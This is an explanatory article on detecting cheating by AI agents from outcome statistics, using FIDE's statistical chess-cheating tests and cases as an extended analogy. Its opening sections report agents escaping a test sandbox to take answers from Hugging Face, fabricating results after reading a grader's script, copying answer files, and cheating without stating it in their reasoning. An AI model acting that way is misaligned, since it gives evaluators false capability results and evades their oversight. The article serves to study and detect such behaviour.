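# Detecting cheating by AI agents from outcome statistics, without reading their reasoning

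## What there is to detect when the reasoning cannot be read

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a command line. Developers and outside evaluators set agents tasks and score the results, and an agent can sometimes cheat by getting the score without doing the work. Many current models write out their reasoning, and an evaluator who can read it may find the cheating described explicitly. Evaluators can also look for cheating with outcome statistics, which cover only what the agent achieved, what it did, and how much time and computation it used.

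In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed a large case of cheating. It had been testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent receives a known software flaw and must turn it into a working attack. The agent proves its success by submitting a secret string, the flag, which it should be able to read only if the attack works. Some agents instead broke out of their isolated test environment and, as OpenAI (2026) reported in its first account, took test solutions from the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

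OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the fuller account that followed in August, reports that the company's internal grader did not check how an agent got its flag, so a copied flag counted the same as an earned one. Most of the agents had already got the right flag by cheating, but many went on to break into Hugging Face's systems because they had read that the published version of the test also checks the method. The intrusion therefore did not raise their scores, and no analysis of scores could have revealed it.

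The copied flags might have left a trace in the agents' results. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by an OpenAI model before the incident, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on an unauthorised message board. A run of correct answers on them would have looked odd, but it would also have looked like progress, since a new and highly capable research model was behind most of the activity. The agents' conduct exposed them instead, when Hugging Face's security team detected an intruder on its systems and a security alert at OpenAI picked up unusual use of account credentials.

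### What counts as cheating

Cheating means getting credit for a task by a route that its rules or purpose exclude. A chess player who consults a computer during a game cheats, and so does an agent that copies an answer key. Data Privacy + Security Insider's *Frontier model evaluations show they cheat* (2026) reprints a similar definition from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which describes cheating as an action outside the task's scope, or against its rules, that an agent takes to reach the goal by a shortcut the task should not permit. AISI's definition also covers failed attempts, which matters when comparing cheating rates from different sources.

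Reward hacking is the kind of cheating in which an agent satisfies the automatic check on a task without doing the intended work. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) describes a clear instance. The task was to build a small machine-learning model in five stages and report its accuracy, but the automatic check looked only for three performance figures and a model file. An agent running DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the checking script, worked out that it never opened the model, made up plausible figures and submitted them with an empty file. The submission passed the check, and Thaman's grader caught the deception only because it recomputed the results on data the agent could not see.

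The problem is older than AI. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (March 2025), recall that in 1902 the government of Hanoi paid citizens for each rat tail they handed in, and people began to farm rats. AI agents have many more ways to cheat. NIST, the US standards institute, points out that an agent that can write and run code, or reach the internet, can complete a task in many unintended ways. Evaluators cannot simply take these tools away, because an agent needs them to do anything worth measuring.

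It is not always obvious where cheating begins. The published version of *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) counts a success only if the agent captures the flag and a separate AI judge, after examining the whole run, agrees that the agent used the flaw it was given. The paper reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags, but only 120 passed this second test. In most of the other 90 cases, the agent had found and attacked a different weakness. The rules exclude this, but it takes real skill, and Wang and colleagues regard it as an important sign of capability in its own right. A count of flags alone does not distinguish between the intended attack, an unintended attack and a stolen answer.

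### The evidence a run leaves behind

An agent's run leaves four kinds of evidence, and another of Thaman's examples contains them all. The task was to search a 50-megabyte log for entries that met certain conditions and write down their identifiers. An honest solution takes about eight tool calls. One agent, running OpenAI's o3, looked around the task folder, found a file of precomputed answers that belonged to the grader, and copied out the answers in two calls.

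The final result was the same correct list an honest agent would have produced. The action record (the run's commands, tool calls and outputs, without the agent's own prose) showed that the agent opened a file not mentioned in the task description. Resource use includes time, steps and tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), and here the agent made a quarter of the usual number of tool calls. The fourth kind of evidence is the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before or between its actions. In a typical example of this sort of shortcut from Thaman's collection, the model writes that checking the extra folder first would be far more efficient than scanning the logs.

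An outcome statistic is a number computed from an agent's results, actions, timing or resource use, not from the content of its reasoning. It can include the length of a chain of thought, since an evaluator may know how many tokens a model used without being able to read them.

The final result is the easiest of these to collect and the easiest to misread. An agent that exploits its environment may appear to have a capability it lacks, according to AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. The error can be large. In June 2026 the evaluation group METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a suite of software tasks and found that the result depended heavily on how it detected and treated cheating. The suite measures a "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of human work, that an agent completes half the time. The horizon was 11.3 hours when cheating counted as failure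 and more than 270 hours when it counted as success, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*. The higher figure is beyond the range in which METR considers the test reliable.

Resource use is also an awkward signal, because cheating can either raise or lower it. The agent with the log file saved effort, but OpenAI attributes the ExploitGym incident mainly to runs that used an exceptionally large amount of reasoning effort, much of it on tasks the agents could not otherwise solve. A rule that flagged only suspiciously quick runs would have missed those runs.

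### Why the written reasoning may fail

Outcome statistics would matter much less if evaluators could always rely on the chain of thought. When it is available and shows the agent's actual reasoning, it is very good evidence. Baker and colleagues found that a monitoring model that read it caught far more cheating than one that saw only actions and outputs. After the July incident, OpenAI similarly concluded that its reasoning monitors, which were not running on those evaluations, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

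Outsiders often have no reasoning to read. Developers may keep the raw text private and show users a summary written by another model. Baker and colleagues mention this arrangement as a way to avoid training the reasoning itself to be presentable. METR had the raw reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol because OpenAI supplied it for the evaluation. A customer, a competition organiser or a rival laboratory could not count on the same access.

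Even when a model's reasoning is available, it can omit the cheating. AISI tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic and reported, in a passage CyberScoop quotes, that all five attempted to cheat, that they "often did not reason about it in their chain-of-thought", and that they did not reliably admit it when asked. Baker and colleagues showed that developers who train a model against a monitor of its reasoning can unintentionally teach it to hide its intent while it continues to cheat.

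In Thaman's benchmark, 72% of the reward-hacking episodes from models that expose their reasoning contained an explicit rationale for the shortcut. Any monitor that depends on the model stating what it is doing would miss the other 28%. Thaman could count these episodes only because the benchmark identifies cheating from command logs, file accesses and recomputed results, so it would have found them even if there had been no reasoning at all.

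The 72% is not a detection rate, because a monitor looking for guilty language could miss some of the rationales. They tend to present the shortcut as ordinary good sense, such as a way to save time or to submit something valid before the deadline. The figure also comes from one set of tasks and from models that have since been superseded, so the proportion may differ for the models AISI tested.

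### How common cheating is

Interpreting a suspicious result requires knowing how often agents cheat in general. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a September review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), collects the year's measurements. METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 attempted to reward hack in about 80% of its attempts at tasks from an early version of MirrorCode, a coding test. The software company Cursor had an AI auditor review 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 Max on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software repairs, and judged that in 63% of the successful runs the agent had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out. The reported rate is lower outside tests. The research group Transluce searched real coding sessions for agents that lied about their success or weakened the checks on their work, and rated nearly 2% of the sessions as severe cases.

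One of these figures is a share of attempts, one a share of successes and one a share of working sessions, and each depends on how the investigators defined cheating. Rogero also finds mixed evidence on whether more capable models cheat more often, though they do cheat in more sophisticated ways.

Models do seem to cheat more when the honest route is harder. Thaman gave 13 models two versions of the same tasks, with the same opportunities to cheat but more honest work in the harder version. The typical successful honest run needed 12 tool calls on the standard version and 23 on the hard one. No model cheated less on the harder tasks, and two that had not cheated at all on the standard ones, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, cheated in 1.8% and 1.2% of hard runs. Neither of those two increases is statistically significant on its own, so the evidence comes from the pattern across all 13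 models.

When Thaman chained tasks together, cheating also rose sharply at the fifth step, the first at which the agent could no longer check its work against the grader's requirements. Closing off the easy opportunities to cheat cut the average rate from 6.5% to 0.8%, with no significant loss in task success. The rate of cheating therefore varies with the task and the setting, even for a single model, and it tends to be highest on difficult tasks, where an honest success would also be most impressive.

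### The statistics, with a coin

Coin flips can illustrate the reasoning behind every outcome statistic. Suppose many people each flip a coin 100 times and report the number of heads. Most use a fair coin, but a few use one that lands heads 60% of the time.

The baseline is the distribution of results expected from an honest player, here someone who flips a fair coin 100 times. The mean is 50 heads, and the standard deviation, which measures how far results typically fall from the mean, is √(100 × ½ × ½) = 5. More than nine in ten honest players will report between 40 and 60 heads.

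A z-score expresses an observed result as a number of standard deviations from the baseline's mean:

z = (observed result − mean) ÷ standard deviation

Someone who reports 65 heads has z = (65 − 50) ÷ 5 = 3. If we approximate the distribution with a bell curve, a result at least this high turns up by luck about once in 750 tries. An exact count for 100 flips gives about once in 570. This is the chance that an honest player reports 65 or more, which people very often mistake for the chance that a player who reports 65 is honest.

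The z-score needs a threshold to become a test. Suppose the test flags any player who reports 65 or more heads. The false-positive rate is the share of honest players it flags, about 0.18% by the exact count. The detection rate is the share of cheating players it flags. For the 60% coin, this is only about 18%, because a cheating player typically reports around 60 heads and needs some luck to reach 65. Lowering the threshold to 58 raises the detection rate to about 70%, but also raises the false-positive rate to nearly 7%. The best threshold depends on how bad it is to accuse an honest player and how bad it is to miss a cheating one.

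To summarize a detector's performance without choosing a threshold, researchers usually report the AUC (area under the curve). This is the probability that the detector scores a random cheating run above a random honest one, with 0.5 for chance and 1 for perfect separation. A detector with a high AUC can still have a poor detection rate when the threshold has to be strict. Counting heads has an AUC of about 0.92 against the 60% coin, but with the threshold at 65 it misses four cheats out of five.

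The last quantity is the base rate, the share of all players who cheat. Suppose 1% of 10,000 players use the crooked coin. At a threshold of 65, the test flags about 18 of the 100 cheats and about 17 of the 9,900 honest players, so nearly half of the flagged players are honest even though the false-positive rate is below one in 500. If half of the 10,000 were cheats, the same threshold would flag about 900 of them and only 9 honest players. The same evidence of 65 heads should therefore lead to quite different conclusions about a player, depending on the base rate.

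The share of honest runs that a test flags and the share of flagged runs that are honest are easily confused. Thaman checked by hand 50 runs that the benchmark's automatic rules had flagged and found that three were flagged by mistake. Thaman calls this a false-positive rate of 6%, but it is the share of flagged runs that were honest. The share of honest runs that the rules flag cannot be calculated from a sample of flagged runs alone. Thaman also checked 50 unflagged runs and found no cheating, which is encouraging, but 50 runs are too few to rule out an occasional miss.

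People have tried to apply this kind of arithmetic to real suspects for longer in chess than in AI, and FIDE, the world chess federation, has used it to judge cases since 2017. There are four views of what such statistics can do: that an extreme enough statistic is proof, that it can only support other evidence, that it is an agent's actions that reveal cheating, and that evaluators must design the test from the start to expose it. These views differ on questions that look easy in the coin example. We know how a fair coin behaves, but it is much less clear whether anyone can predict how an honest player or agent will perform, and therefore how many honest runs a test would flag. Unlike a crooked coin, a cheat might also adapt to the threshold and stay just below it.

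## The view that an extreme statistic is proof: FIDE's test for chess

A chess arbiter who suspects a player of using a computer has much the same problem as an evaluator who can't read an AI agent's chain of thought. The player may have hidden a phone or earpiece too well for a search to find it. But outside help is only useful if it changes the moves, and the moves are recorded. If they match a strong chess program's choices far more often than an honest player of the suspect's strength would be expected to, luck eventually stops being a serious explanation. On this view, a large enough z-score is proof of cheating even if no device is found.

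FIDE has written a version of this view into its rules. Under its *Fair Play Regulations* (2024), a z-score above an official threshold creates a presumption of cheating, which the player must then rebut in disciplinary proceedings. The regulations approve only one method of computing the score, developed by Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo.

Chess suits this kind of test unusually well. Every serious player has an Elo rating, a number based on past results, and a player rated 200 points above an opponent is expected to score about 75%. International masters and grandmasters are typically rated 2400 to 2600. *Cheating Detection and Cognitive Modeling at Chess* (Regan, 2024) gives a rating of 3544 for the program Stockfish 16, which can therefore assess the moves of even the best humans. There are also large archives of games by players at every level, most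 of them presumably honest.

### Why the raw match rate misleads

The obvious statistic is the share of a player's moves that match a chess engine's first choice, but many positions offer no real choice. When an opponent captures a queen and the only sensible reply is to recapture, a beginner and a cheat will both match the engine.

*Prof. Regan's statistical system explained*, an article by Regan for tournament arbiters, gives the normal range. Over 100 moves, a player rated 1400 matches Stockfish 16 about 39 times, a player rated near 2100 about 50 times, and a player rated 2800 about 61 times. If 20 of the 100 positions have a forced or obvious best move, the match rate on the other 80 ranges from almost 25% to just over 50%.

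In 100 moves, a club player therefore matches the engine only 22 fewer times than the best player in the world, and the mix of positions can shift the count by more than half that difference. Suppose a 2100 player has a run of forcing games in which 40 of 100 moves are obvious. If the player shows the usual skill on the other 60, they should match the engine 62 or 63 times, more than a 2800 player averages in ordinary games.

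Accusers can also inflate the count of matches without meaning to. A program changes its preferred move as it searches deeper, and someone checking a rival's games at home may count a match if the program preferred the rival's move at any point in the search. Accusers may also pick out the stretch of moves that looks most suspicious. Regan's procedure fixes the length of the search and covers whole games by default.

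### From move values to probabilities

Regan's solution is to predict how likely an honest player of a given rating is to choose each legal move in each position. Economists use similar models to predict how people will choose among ways of getting to downtown San Francisco, given the time and cost of each. The chess version replaces time and cost with the values that a strong chess program gives to the moves (Regan 2024, *Cheating Detection and Player Estimation*). The values are in pawns, so +1.50 means that the player to move is effectively a pawn and a half ahead. The model's only information about chess is these values and how they change as the program searches deeper.

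Let p₁ be the probability that the player chooses the best move, and let δᵢ be the amount by which move i is worse than the best. The probability of move i is then

pᵢ = p₁^exp((δᵢ/s)^c)

where exp is the exponential function. If a move is as good as the best, δ is zero, the exponent is 1, and the two moves are equally likely. As δ grows, the exponent rises, and since p₁ is less than 1, raising it to a higher power gives a smaller probability. All the probabilities must add up to 1, which determines p₁.

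The two parameters describe the player. The sensitivity s measures how well the player perceives small differences, and lower is better because a small δ then counts for more. The consistency c measures how well the player avoids large mistakes, and higher is better. Regan fitted both to in-person games played at the traditional slow speed between 2010 and 2019. He grouped players within 10 points of a series of ratings from 1025 to 2825, using wider groups at the two ends of the scale.

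To see the formula at work, take a position with only three legal moves, where the second-best is 0.05 pawns worse than the best and the third is 0.30 pawns worse. For a strong tournament field in Montreal in 1979, Regan obtained s = 0.04121 and c = 0.38525, which correspond to a rating of about 2575. These values give:

| Move | δ in pawns | (δ/s)^c | Exponent | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
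| Best | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.666 |
| Second | 0.05 | 1.08 | 2.94 | 0.303 |
| Third | 0.30 | 2.15 | 8.57 | 0.031 |

A player of this strength should find the best move about two times in three. If the alternatives were two and three pawns worse, the same calculation would give the best move a probability of 96%. Finding the best move in that position is almost no evidence of cheating, so the model gives it almost no weight.

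The parameters can also separate styles of play. Anatoly Karpov and Mikhail Tal shared first place in Montreal, and Regan fitted s = 0.01558 and c = 0.30702 to Karpov's games and s = 0.02623 and c = 0.36474 to Tal's. For a move 0.05 pawns worse than the best, the exponent is 4.2 for Karpov and 3.5 for Tal, so the model predicts that Karpov will make fewer small slips. For a move two pawns worse, the exponent is 85 for Karpov and 129 for Tal, so it predicts that Tal will blunder less often. This fits Karpov's reputation as a strategist and Tal's as a tactician.

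In most models of choice, the probability of an inferior option is a multiple of p₁. Regan adopted the more unusual double exponential, which makes it a power of p₁, because the standard version badly underestimated how often people play the second- and third-best moves when he fitted it to chess games. The double exponential still underestimates how often they do, but only slightly.

The formula as given always makes the best move the most likely one, but real players fall into traps. Regan therefore also considers how a move's value changes as the program searches deeper, because moves that look good at first but fail later tempt human players. With this addition, the model predicts that an inferior move is more likely than the best one in about 15% of positions, and its predictions are correct 2 to 3 percentage points more often.

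### From probabilities to a z-score

Before testing a player, Regan removes moves that reveal little about skill. *Predictive Modeling and Fraud Detection in Chess* (Regan, 2017), a talk to FIDE's Ethics Commission, lists the exclusions: the first eight turns, later opening moves that players rated 2300 or higher have already played, positions where one side is more than three pawns ahead, and sequences in which the players repeat moves. Positions with only one legal move can stay, because each adds one to both the expected and the actual number of matches.

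The next step is to look up s and c for the player's rating. These values do not come from the suspect's own games, because a model fitted to a cheat's moves would predict those moves well. In 2017 Regan gave players some leeway by using the values for a rating 25 points higher than their own.

The model then gives a probability p₁ of a match for each remaining move. The expected number of matches is the sum of these probabilities. If the moves are independent, the variance is the sum of p₁(1 − p₁) over all positions, and the standard deviation is its square root.

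Suppose a player makes 200 relevant moves, and the model predicts that 55% of them will match, but 72% do. That is 144 matches instead of 110, an excess of 34. If every move had the same 55% chance of matching, the standard deviation would be √(200 × 0.55 × 0.45) = 7.04, and z = 34 ÷ 7.04 = 4.8. The chance of getting a result at least this high by luck is less than one in a million.

Real positions vary in how likely a match is, which changes z. If 40 of the 200 moves were forced and the other 160 each had a 44% chance of matching, the expected total would still be 110, but the standard deviation would fall to 6.3 and z would rise to 5.4. Forced moves add no randomness, so an excess of 34 on the remaining moves is harder to explain as luck.

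An adjustment in the other direction allows for dependence between neighbouring moves, since a player who is following a plan may find several good moves in a row for a single reason. Regan (2022), in *Statistical Chess Cheating Detection*, lowers z-scores by 10–15% to account for this. That reduces the 4.8 to between 4.1 and 4.35, a range that includes FIDE's threshold of 4.25 for online games but is well below the 5.00 it requires for games in person. To reach 5.00 after the adjustment, the player would need about 150 matches in 200 moves, or 75%.

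A player rated roughly 2400 is expected to match the program on 55% of moves. If that player matched it 61% of the time, like a 2800 player, the z-score over 200 moves would be only 1.7 before any adjustment. An honest grandmaster could therefore play far above their usual level for a whole tournament without coming near the threshold, which is perhaps the best argument for treating an extreme score as proof by itself. The argument is weaker for low-rated players. A 1400 player who suddenly matched at the 2800 rate would have a raw z-score of 6.4, so the interpretation depends heavily on whether the 1400 rating is accurate.

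Move-matching is the first of three tests. The second, the equal-top-value test, counts any of the best moves as a match in the 8–10% of positions that have more than one. The third, average scaled difference, measures how much value the player's moves lose, on a scale that discounts errors when one side is already far ahead. In the three-move position above, the expected loss is 0.303 × 0.05 + 0.031 × 0.30, or about 0.024 pawns. A player who loses much less value than expected over many moves gets a high z-score on this test, even if many of the moves were the program's second choice.

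Regan combines the three results into one overall z-score. The tests measure different aspects of the same moves, so agreement among them is reassuring, but it is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent tests.

The model can also work backwards from a player's moves to a rating. Regan fits s and c to the player's own games and converts them into an Intrinsic Performance Rating (IPR), which measures the quality of the moves regardless of who won. For Montreal, Karpov's IPR was 2625 ± 155 and Tal's was 2730 ± 185, although Karpov had the higher official rating. The margins are wide even with 18 games per player.

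An IPR helps show what a z-score means in chess terms. Regan told the Ethics Commission that an IPR above 3000, in the range of computers, is a further sign of cheating. An IPR of 2500 from an 1800 player is still within human reach and might leave some doubt. The margins on an IPR are measurement errors, however, and do not test whether the player cheated.

### Screening and the full test

In 2017, the full model took four to eight hours to analyze a game on one processor core, while a simpler screening test took five to ten minutes. The screening test counts the player's moves that match the engine's, measures the average loss of value, and compares both with the averages for the player's rating. The result is the Raw Outlier Index, which has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 5, like the number of heads in 100 coin flips.

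Regan treats a score of 65 as an amber alert, 70 as orange and 75 as red. For an honest player, a 65 is as rare as 65 heads in 100 tosses of a fair coin, so organisers of an event as large as the Chess Olympiad should expect one or two such scores. A score below 60 may be enough for an arbiter to dismiss a complaint that rests only on someone's home analysis. A higher score can justify asking for the full test if there is also some other kind of evidence.

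When the full test follows, it most often shows that the player faced positions that were more forcing or clear-cut than usual. For the 2100 player with 40 obvious moves in 100, screening would compare about 62 matches with an average of 50 and return an index of about 62. The full test would predict about 62 matches from the actual positions and return a z-score near zero. Regan reports that players who scored above 65 in screening often score in the completely normal range on the full test.

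In 2023 Regan's screening gave an index of 75 to a player rated in the 1400s who had scored only 4 points from 9 games. Read as a z-score, 75 would be 5.00, which luck alone should produce about once in 3.5 million performances. FIDE's prize events include nearly 100,000 performances a year, so honest play should produce an index that high about once in 35 years. What happened is unclear, but a cheat would normally expect to win more games. Regan bases statistical judgments only on the full test, and reports screening results on the coin scale partly as a reminder that they are not verdicts.

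### How the number became a presumption

FIDE did not always accept statistics alone as proof. In 2017, when Regan addressed the Ethics Commission, the guidelines used a threshold of 2.75, which an honest player exceeds about 3 times in 1,000, together with physical or behavioural evidence. Regan said a lower threshold of 2.00 was common in academic publishing and might be acceptable in civil cases, but he thought it fell short of the standard in sports law.

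That standard is comfortable satisfaction, which lies between the balance of probabilities and proof beyond reasonable doubt. The Court of Arbitration for Sport, which hears appeals against sports federations' decisions, uses this standard without assigning it a percentage. Regan interprets it as a final confidence of 99% to 99.9% that the player cheated, and FIDE's rules adopt the same range.

Online, a z-score above 4.25 currently creates a presumption of cheating. About one honest performance in 100,000 would score that high. The threshold for in-person games is 5.00, which about one honest performance in 3.5 million would reach. It is higher because cheating is much rarer in person, so an extreme result is more likely to be luck. Physicists used the same threshold of five standard deviations to announce the discovery of the Higgs boson. A z-score of 2.50 or more can support other evidence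 of cheating.

FIDE's *Anti-Cheating Regulations* (2022) already contained the presumption, with all three numbers, although it is often associated with the 2024 regulations. FIDE's (2024) table of changes for the later version shows only small edits to the wording of these articles, such as an explanation of what a z-score is.

The thresholds have not changed since. In December 2025 FIDE's Council updated its fair play definitions, financial rules and title rules, but not the regulations containing the thresholds (FIDE, 2025). The decisions published up to 24 November 2026 do not change them either (FIDE, 2026).

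The presumption alone does not convict a player. A panel investigates, the Fair Play Commission votes on whether to send the case forward, and the Ethics and Disciplinary Commission judges it. The player can challenge the statistic as well as the accusation. Regan has suggested several reasonable defences, including that the player's style is more tactical or more positional than is typical for the rating, that some moves were prepared at home, that a sequence of moves followed a single plan, or that other programs recommend different moves at critical moments.

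Some of these defences can make a difference. In the 200-move example, if the player showed that ten of the matching moves were home preparation, the raw z-score would drop from 4.8 to 4.3. But the player would need the analysis of each position to know which moves to contest, and might need an expert to recalculate the score.

FIDE's rules treat a complaint as manifestly unfounded if it is based solely on an unsupported assumption that someone is playing above their rating. The approved z-score also measures how far someone is playing above their rating, but it can create a presumption of guilt because it uses a better method.

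### How far the validation reaches

The main check is whether honest players get the z-scores that a bell curve predicts. Regan cannot test a large number of honest players at every rating, because the archives hold only several hundred or a few thousand suitable games at each level. Regan instead builds artificial "Frankenstein Players" by drawing games at random from a rating level and taking a random side of each.

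By 2017 Regan had run 10,000 trials of nine games at each rating level from 1600 to 2700. The model's margins fitted closely between 2300 and 2500 and were wider than necessary elsewhere, which favours the accused. Regan tested later versions in millions of trials, mainly with sets of 4, 9 and 16 games. Regan uses these trials both to check the results and to set the adjustment for dependence. Regan estimates that the model's predictions have a relative error of about 4% at most rating levels, small enough for a bookmaker with a 5% margin to offer bets on individual moves.

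This is much better evidence than most accusations of cheating have, but it is weakest for extreme scores, where the presumption applies. Ten thousand trials should produce about 13 z-scores above 3.00, enough for a rough comparison with the bell curve. A score above 5.00 should appear in only about one of every 350 such sets of trials. Several million trials should produce one or two scores that high, but these trials reuse the same games many times. The figure of one in 3.5 million therefore depends on the bell curve holding far beyond the range where anyone can check it thoroughly.

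The artificial players also differ from real ones in having an average style, because each is assembled from nine people's games. A real person may be consistently more tactical than others with the same rating, or may be improving quickly, and such differences persist from game to game instead of cancelling out.

Errors in the expected match rate become more serious in large samples. If the rate is one percentage point too low, the error over 200 moves is two matches, or about 0.3 standard deviations. Over 10,000 moves it is 100 matches, or 2 standard deviations, even if the player never cheated. Regan warns about this problem for players with more than 300 games in Chess.com's weekly Titled Tuesday tournaments, a sample far larger than the sets used for validation.

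Results from real tournaments also give some support to the claim that high scores are as rare as they should be, at least up to a z-score of 3.25. By 2012 Regan had compared more than 5,000 performances in open tournaments with an earlier program, Rybka 3, and only one player had matched it more than 70% of the time. That player, at a 2010 event in Paris, matched 71% and had a z-score of 3.25, which corresponds to odds of about one in 1,700. The archive contained about three times 1,700 other performances, and none had as high a match rate.

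All these checks concern false positives. Regan calls a model safe if its false positives are as rare as the bell curve predicts, and sensitive if it catches cheats. A model can be safe without being sensitive. Regan has deliberately given up some sensitivity to keep the calculation explainable and robust, arguing that neural networks have proved brittle. This seems the right choice for a test that can end a career, but it means that a low z-score is only weak evidence that a player didn't cheat.

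### The risk of relying on one model

One objection to approving only one model is that an error in its equation, training data or software could affect every case that FIDE judges on statistics. The accused would have no other official method to appeal to.

Regan's procedure has some safeguards. It uses more than one chess program, and the full test analyses positions differently from the screening test. A second person with the same software and settings should get the same answer. Regan has also already changed the procedure once in response to outside criticism, when he adopted the equal-top-value test recommended in a paper by Barnes and Hernandez-Castro.

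The regulations also leave room for competitors. Any method that FIDE approves can express its results as z-scores and use the same thresholds. A second method would be most valuable if it used different evidence, such as the timing of moves, mouse clicks and changes of window that online platforms record. For two independent scores of equal weight, Regan gives the combined score as

z = (z₁ + z₂) ÷ √2

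Two scores of 3.5 would combine to 4.95, though neither would reach the online threshold alone. The formula does not apply if the two methods share their errors.

FIDE can consult more than one expert, as it did in the case of Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion who had published statistics about named players' online games. Kramnik described the posts as requests for investigation and denied accusing anyone. FIDE's disciplinary chamber ruled against him in July 2026. FIDE's *Case no. 12/2025* (2026) records that the investigating panel drew on four experts, including Regan. Another of the four, David Smerdon, applied Kramnik's parameters to the top 50 blitz players on Chess.com and found that their winning streaks were normal.

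A majority of the chamber held that Kramnik's method lacked scientific validation and was not an adequate basis for publicly linking players to cheating. The chamber declined to call the method definitively unreliable, because Kramnik had not fully disclosed how it worked. Nobody can properly test a number produced by a secret method, which is a good reason to prefer Regan's published equation to a more powerful but secret one. But the chamber was reviewing claims about streaks and accuracy, not a z-score from the approved test, and FIDE's rules do not require a second opinion on such a score.

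A second approved method would protect players against mistakes in Regan's equation or code, but it would help less if a player's rating were wrong. FIDE defines the z-score as a deviation from the fair play projected for someone of comparable Elo rating, so any other method would have to start from the same rating.

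## The view that statistics only support other evidence: what FIDE's cases taught

Under FIDE's current rules, a high enough z-score can create a presumption of cheating on its own. In the best-known cases, its disciplinary panels have also had other evidence, such as a phone, a confession or a player's refusal to be searched. Some people think panels should always require such evidence, because a statistic can show that luck is an unlikely explanation for a player's moves, but only evidence from outside the moves can show that cheating is the right one. Regan is cautious about relying on his test alone. In the Los Angeles Times' *A top expert on chess cheating explains how AI has transformed human play* (2022), he calls it "very difficult" to prove cheating by statistics when nobody has observed anything suspicious.

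Similarly, an evaluator of AI agents can treat a suspicious score as sufficient proof of cheating, or as a reason to search the action record for the equivalent of the chess player's phone, such as an answer file that the agent copied.

### What a 78% match rate meant in 2006

In 2006 Vladimir Kramnik and Veselin Topolov played a match for the world chess championship. Topolov's manager, Danailov, accused Kramnik of using a computer. To support the charge, he published a count in which about 78% of Kramnik's moves over the first five games matched the first choice of the program Fritz 9.

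FIDE's Ethics Commission discussed this episode years later in its *Motivation*, which gives its reasons for two 2017 decisions. The Commission pointed out that most of the 32 relevant moves were completely forced and that several other positions had more than one best move. If 20 of the 32 moves were forced and an honest player matched the program on half of the rest, the expected count would be 26, or 81%. A match rate of 78% would then be slightly below what is expected of an honest player.

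The commission sanctioned Topalov and Danailov for making an unsubstantiated accusation. It sanctioned Shakhriyar Mamedyarov for the same reason, after he accused an opponent at a Moscow tournament in 2009 because the opponent's moves matched the first choices of the program Rybka. Both accusations relied on a count of matching moves without a baseline for honest play, and FIDE punished only the accusers.

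### Tetimov and Ricciardi

FIDE's convictions for computer cheating before 2017 rested on physical evidence or the involvement of an accomplice. Gaioz Nigalidze consulted a chess program on a device during play, and an intermediary in the playing hall signalled moves to Sébastien Feller. The cases of Ivan Tetimov and Arcangelo Ricciardi, which the commission decided together in April 2017, were the first in which it took statistical evidence into account.

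Tetimov, a Bulgarian player rated 2158, led the top section of a tournament in Benidorm in 2014 with 8 points from 9 games, against opponents of about his own strength. For the last two hours of his ninth game, he kept his left thumb over his left ear while he moved the pieces and wrote down the moves with his right hand. After the game, he let the chief arbiter look into his right ear with a torch. When the arbiter turned to the left ear, Tetimov became nervous and refused to continue, and the organisers expelled him.

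Nobody ever found a device. Tetimov later said that his Spanish was poor, that the witness he had asked for was absent, and that nobody had explained what would happen if he refused. The arbiters did not believe him, partly because he had gone through an inspection at another tournament a few months earlier.

Ricciardi, an Italian rated 1829, was seeded 35th of 63 players in Imperia in 2015. He led after seven rounds and had beaten opponents rated 2407 and 2378. The chief arbiter watched him closely because of these results. Ricciardi wore a thick, fully buttoned shirt in a hot room and never got up during a game. He usually sat with his right thumb under his left armpit, and he blinked rapidly before he moved. Unlike most people, he also spent about the same time on every move in complex positions.

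When the arbiters searched Ricciardi after the fifth round, he refused to take off his shirt. Before the eighth round, he set off a metal detector. The arbiters found a pendant around his neck, with wires leading to a small box under his armpit, all sewn to his undershirt. Ricciardi called the pendant a lucky charm, would not let anyone examine it, and left the tournament. The officials suspected that it held a camera and that an accomplice was sending back moves in Morse code, but they never established that the device could transmit anything.

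### The numbers in the two cases

Regan's test compares a player with others of the same rating, so he first had to choose a rating for each man. He assumed that both had played honestly, so he counted the rating points they gained from the suspicious games. This raised Tetimov from 2158 to 2236, and Regan added 24 points for uncertainty to reach 2260. The same two adjustments raised Ricciardi from 1829 to 1950 and then to 1968. Both adjustments raised the predicted standard of play and so lowered the z-scores.

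The samples were small. After the usual exclusions, Regan had 288 moves from Tetimov's nine games and 124 from six of Ricciardi's seven. The other Ricciardi game was too short to use. The official test used the program Rybka 3, and Regan repeated it with three others. The table gives the combined z-score and the Intrinsic Performance Rating (IPR) from each program.

| Program | Tetimov: z-score | Tetimov: IPR | Ricciardi: z-score | Ricciardi: IPR |
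|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rybka 3 (official) | 4.52 | 3105 ± 105 | 4.37 | 3070 ± 235 |
| Houdini 4 | 4.50 | 3070 ± 130 | 4.99 | 3125 ± 285 |
| Komodo 10.2 | 4.69 | 3030 ± 175 | 5.13 | 3095 ± 345 |
| Stockfish 7 | 3.00 | 2900 ± 155 | 4.22 | 3035 ± 260 |

An honest player should reach Tetimov's official score about once in 300,000 performances and Ricciardi's about once in 150,000. According to Regan, roughly 1,000 performances are published each week. At that rate, an honest player somewhere in the world should reach a score like Tetimov's by luck about once every six years. It is very unlikely that this player would also have covered an ear for two hours and refused to let anyone look inside it.

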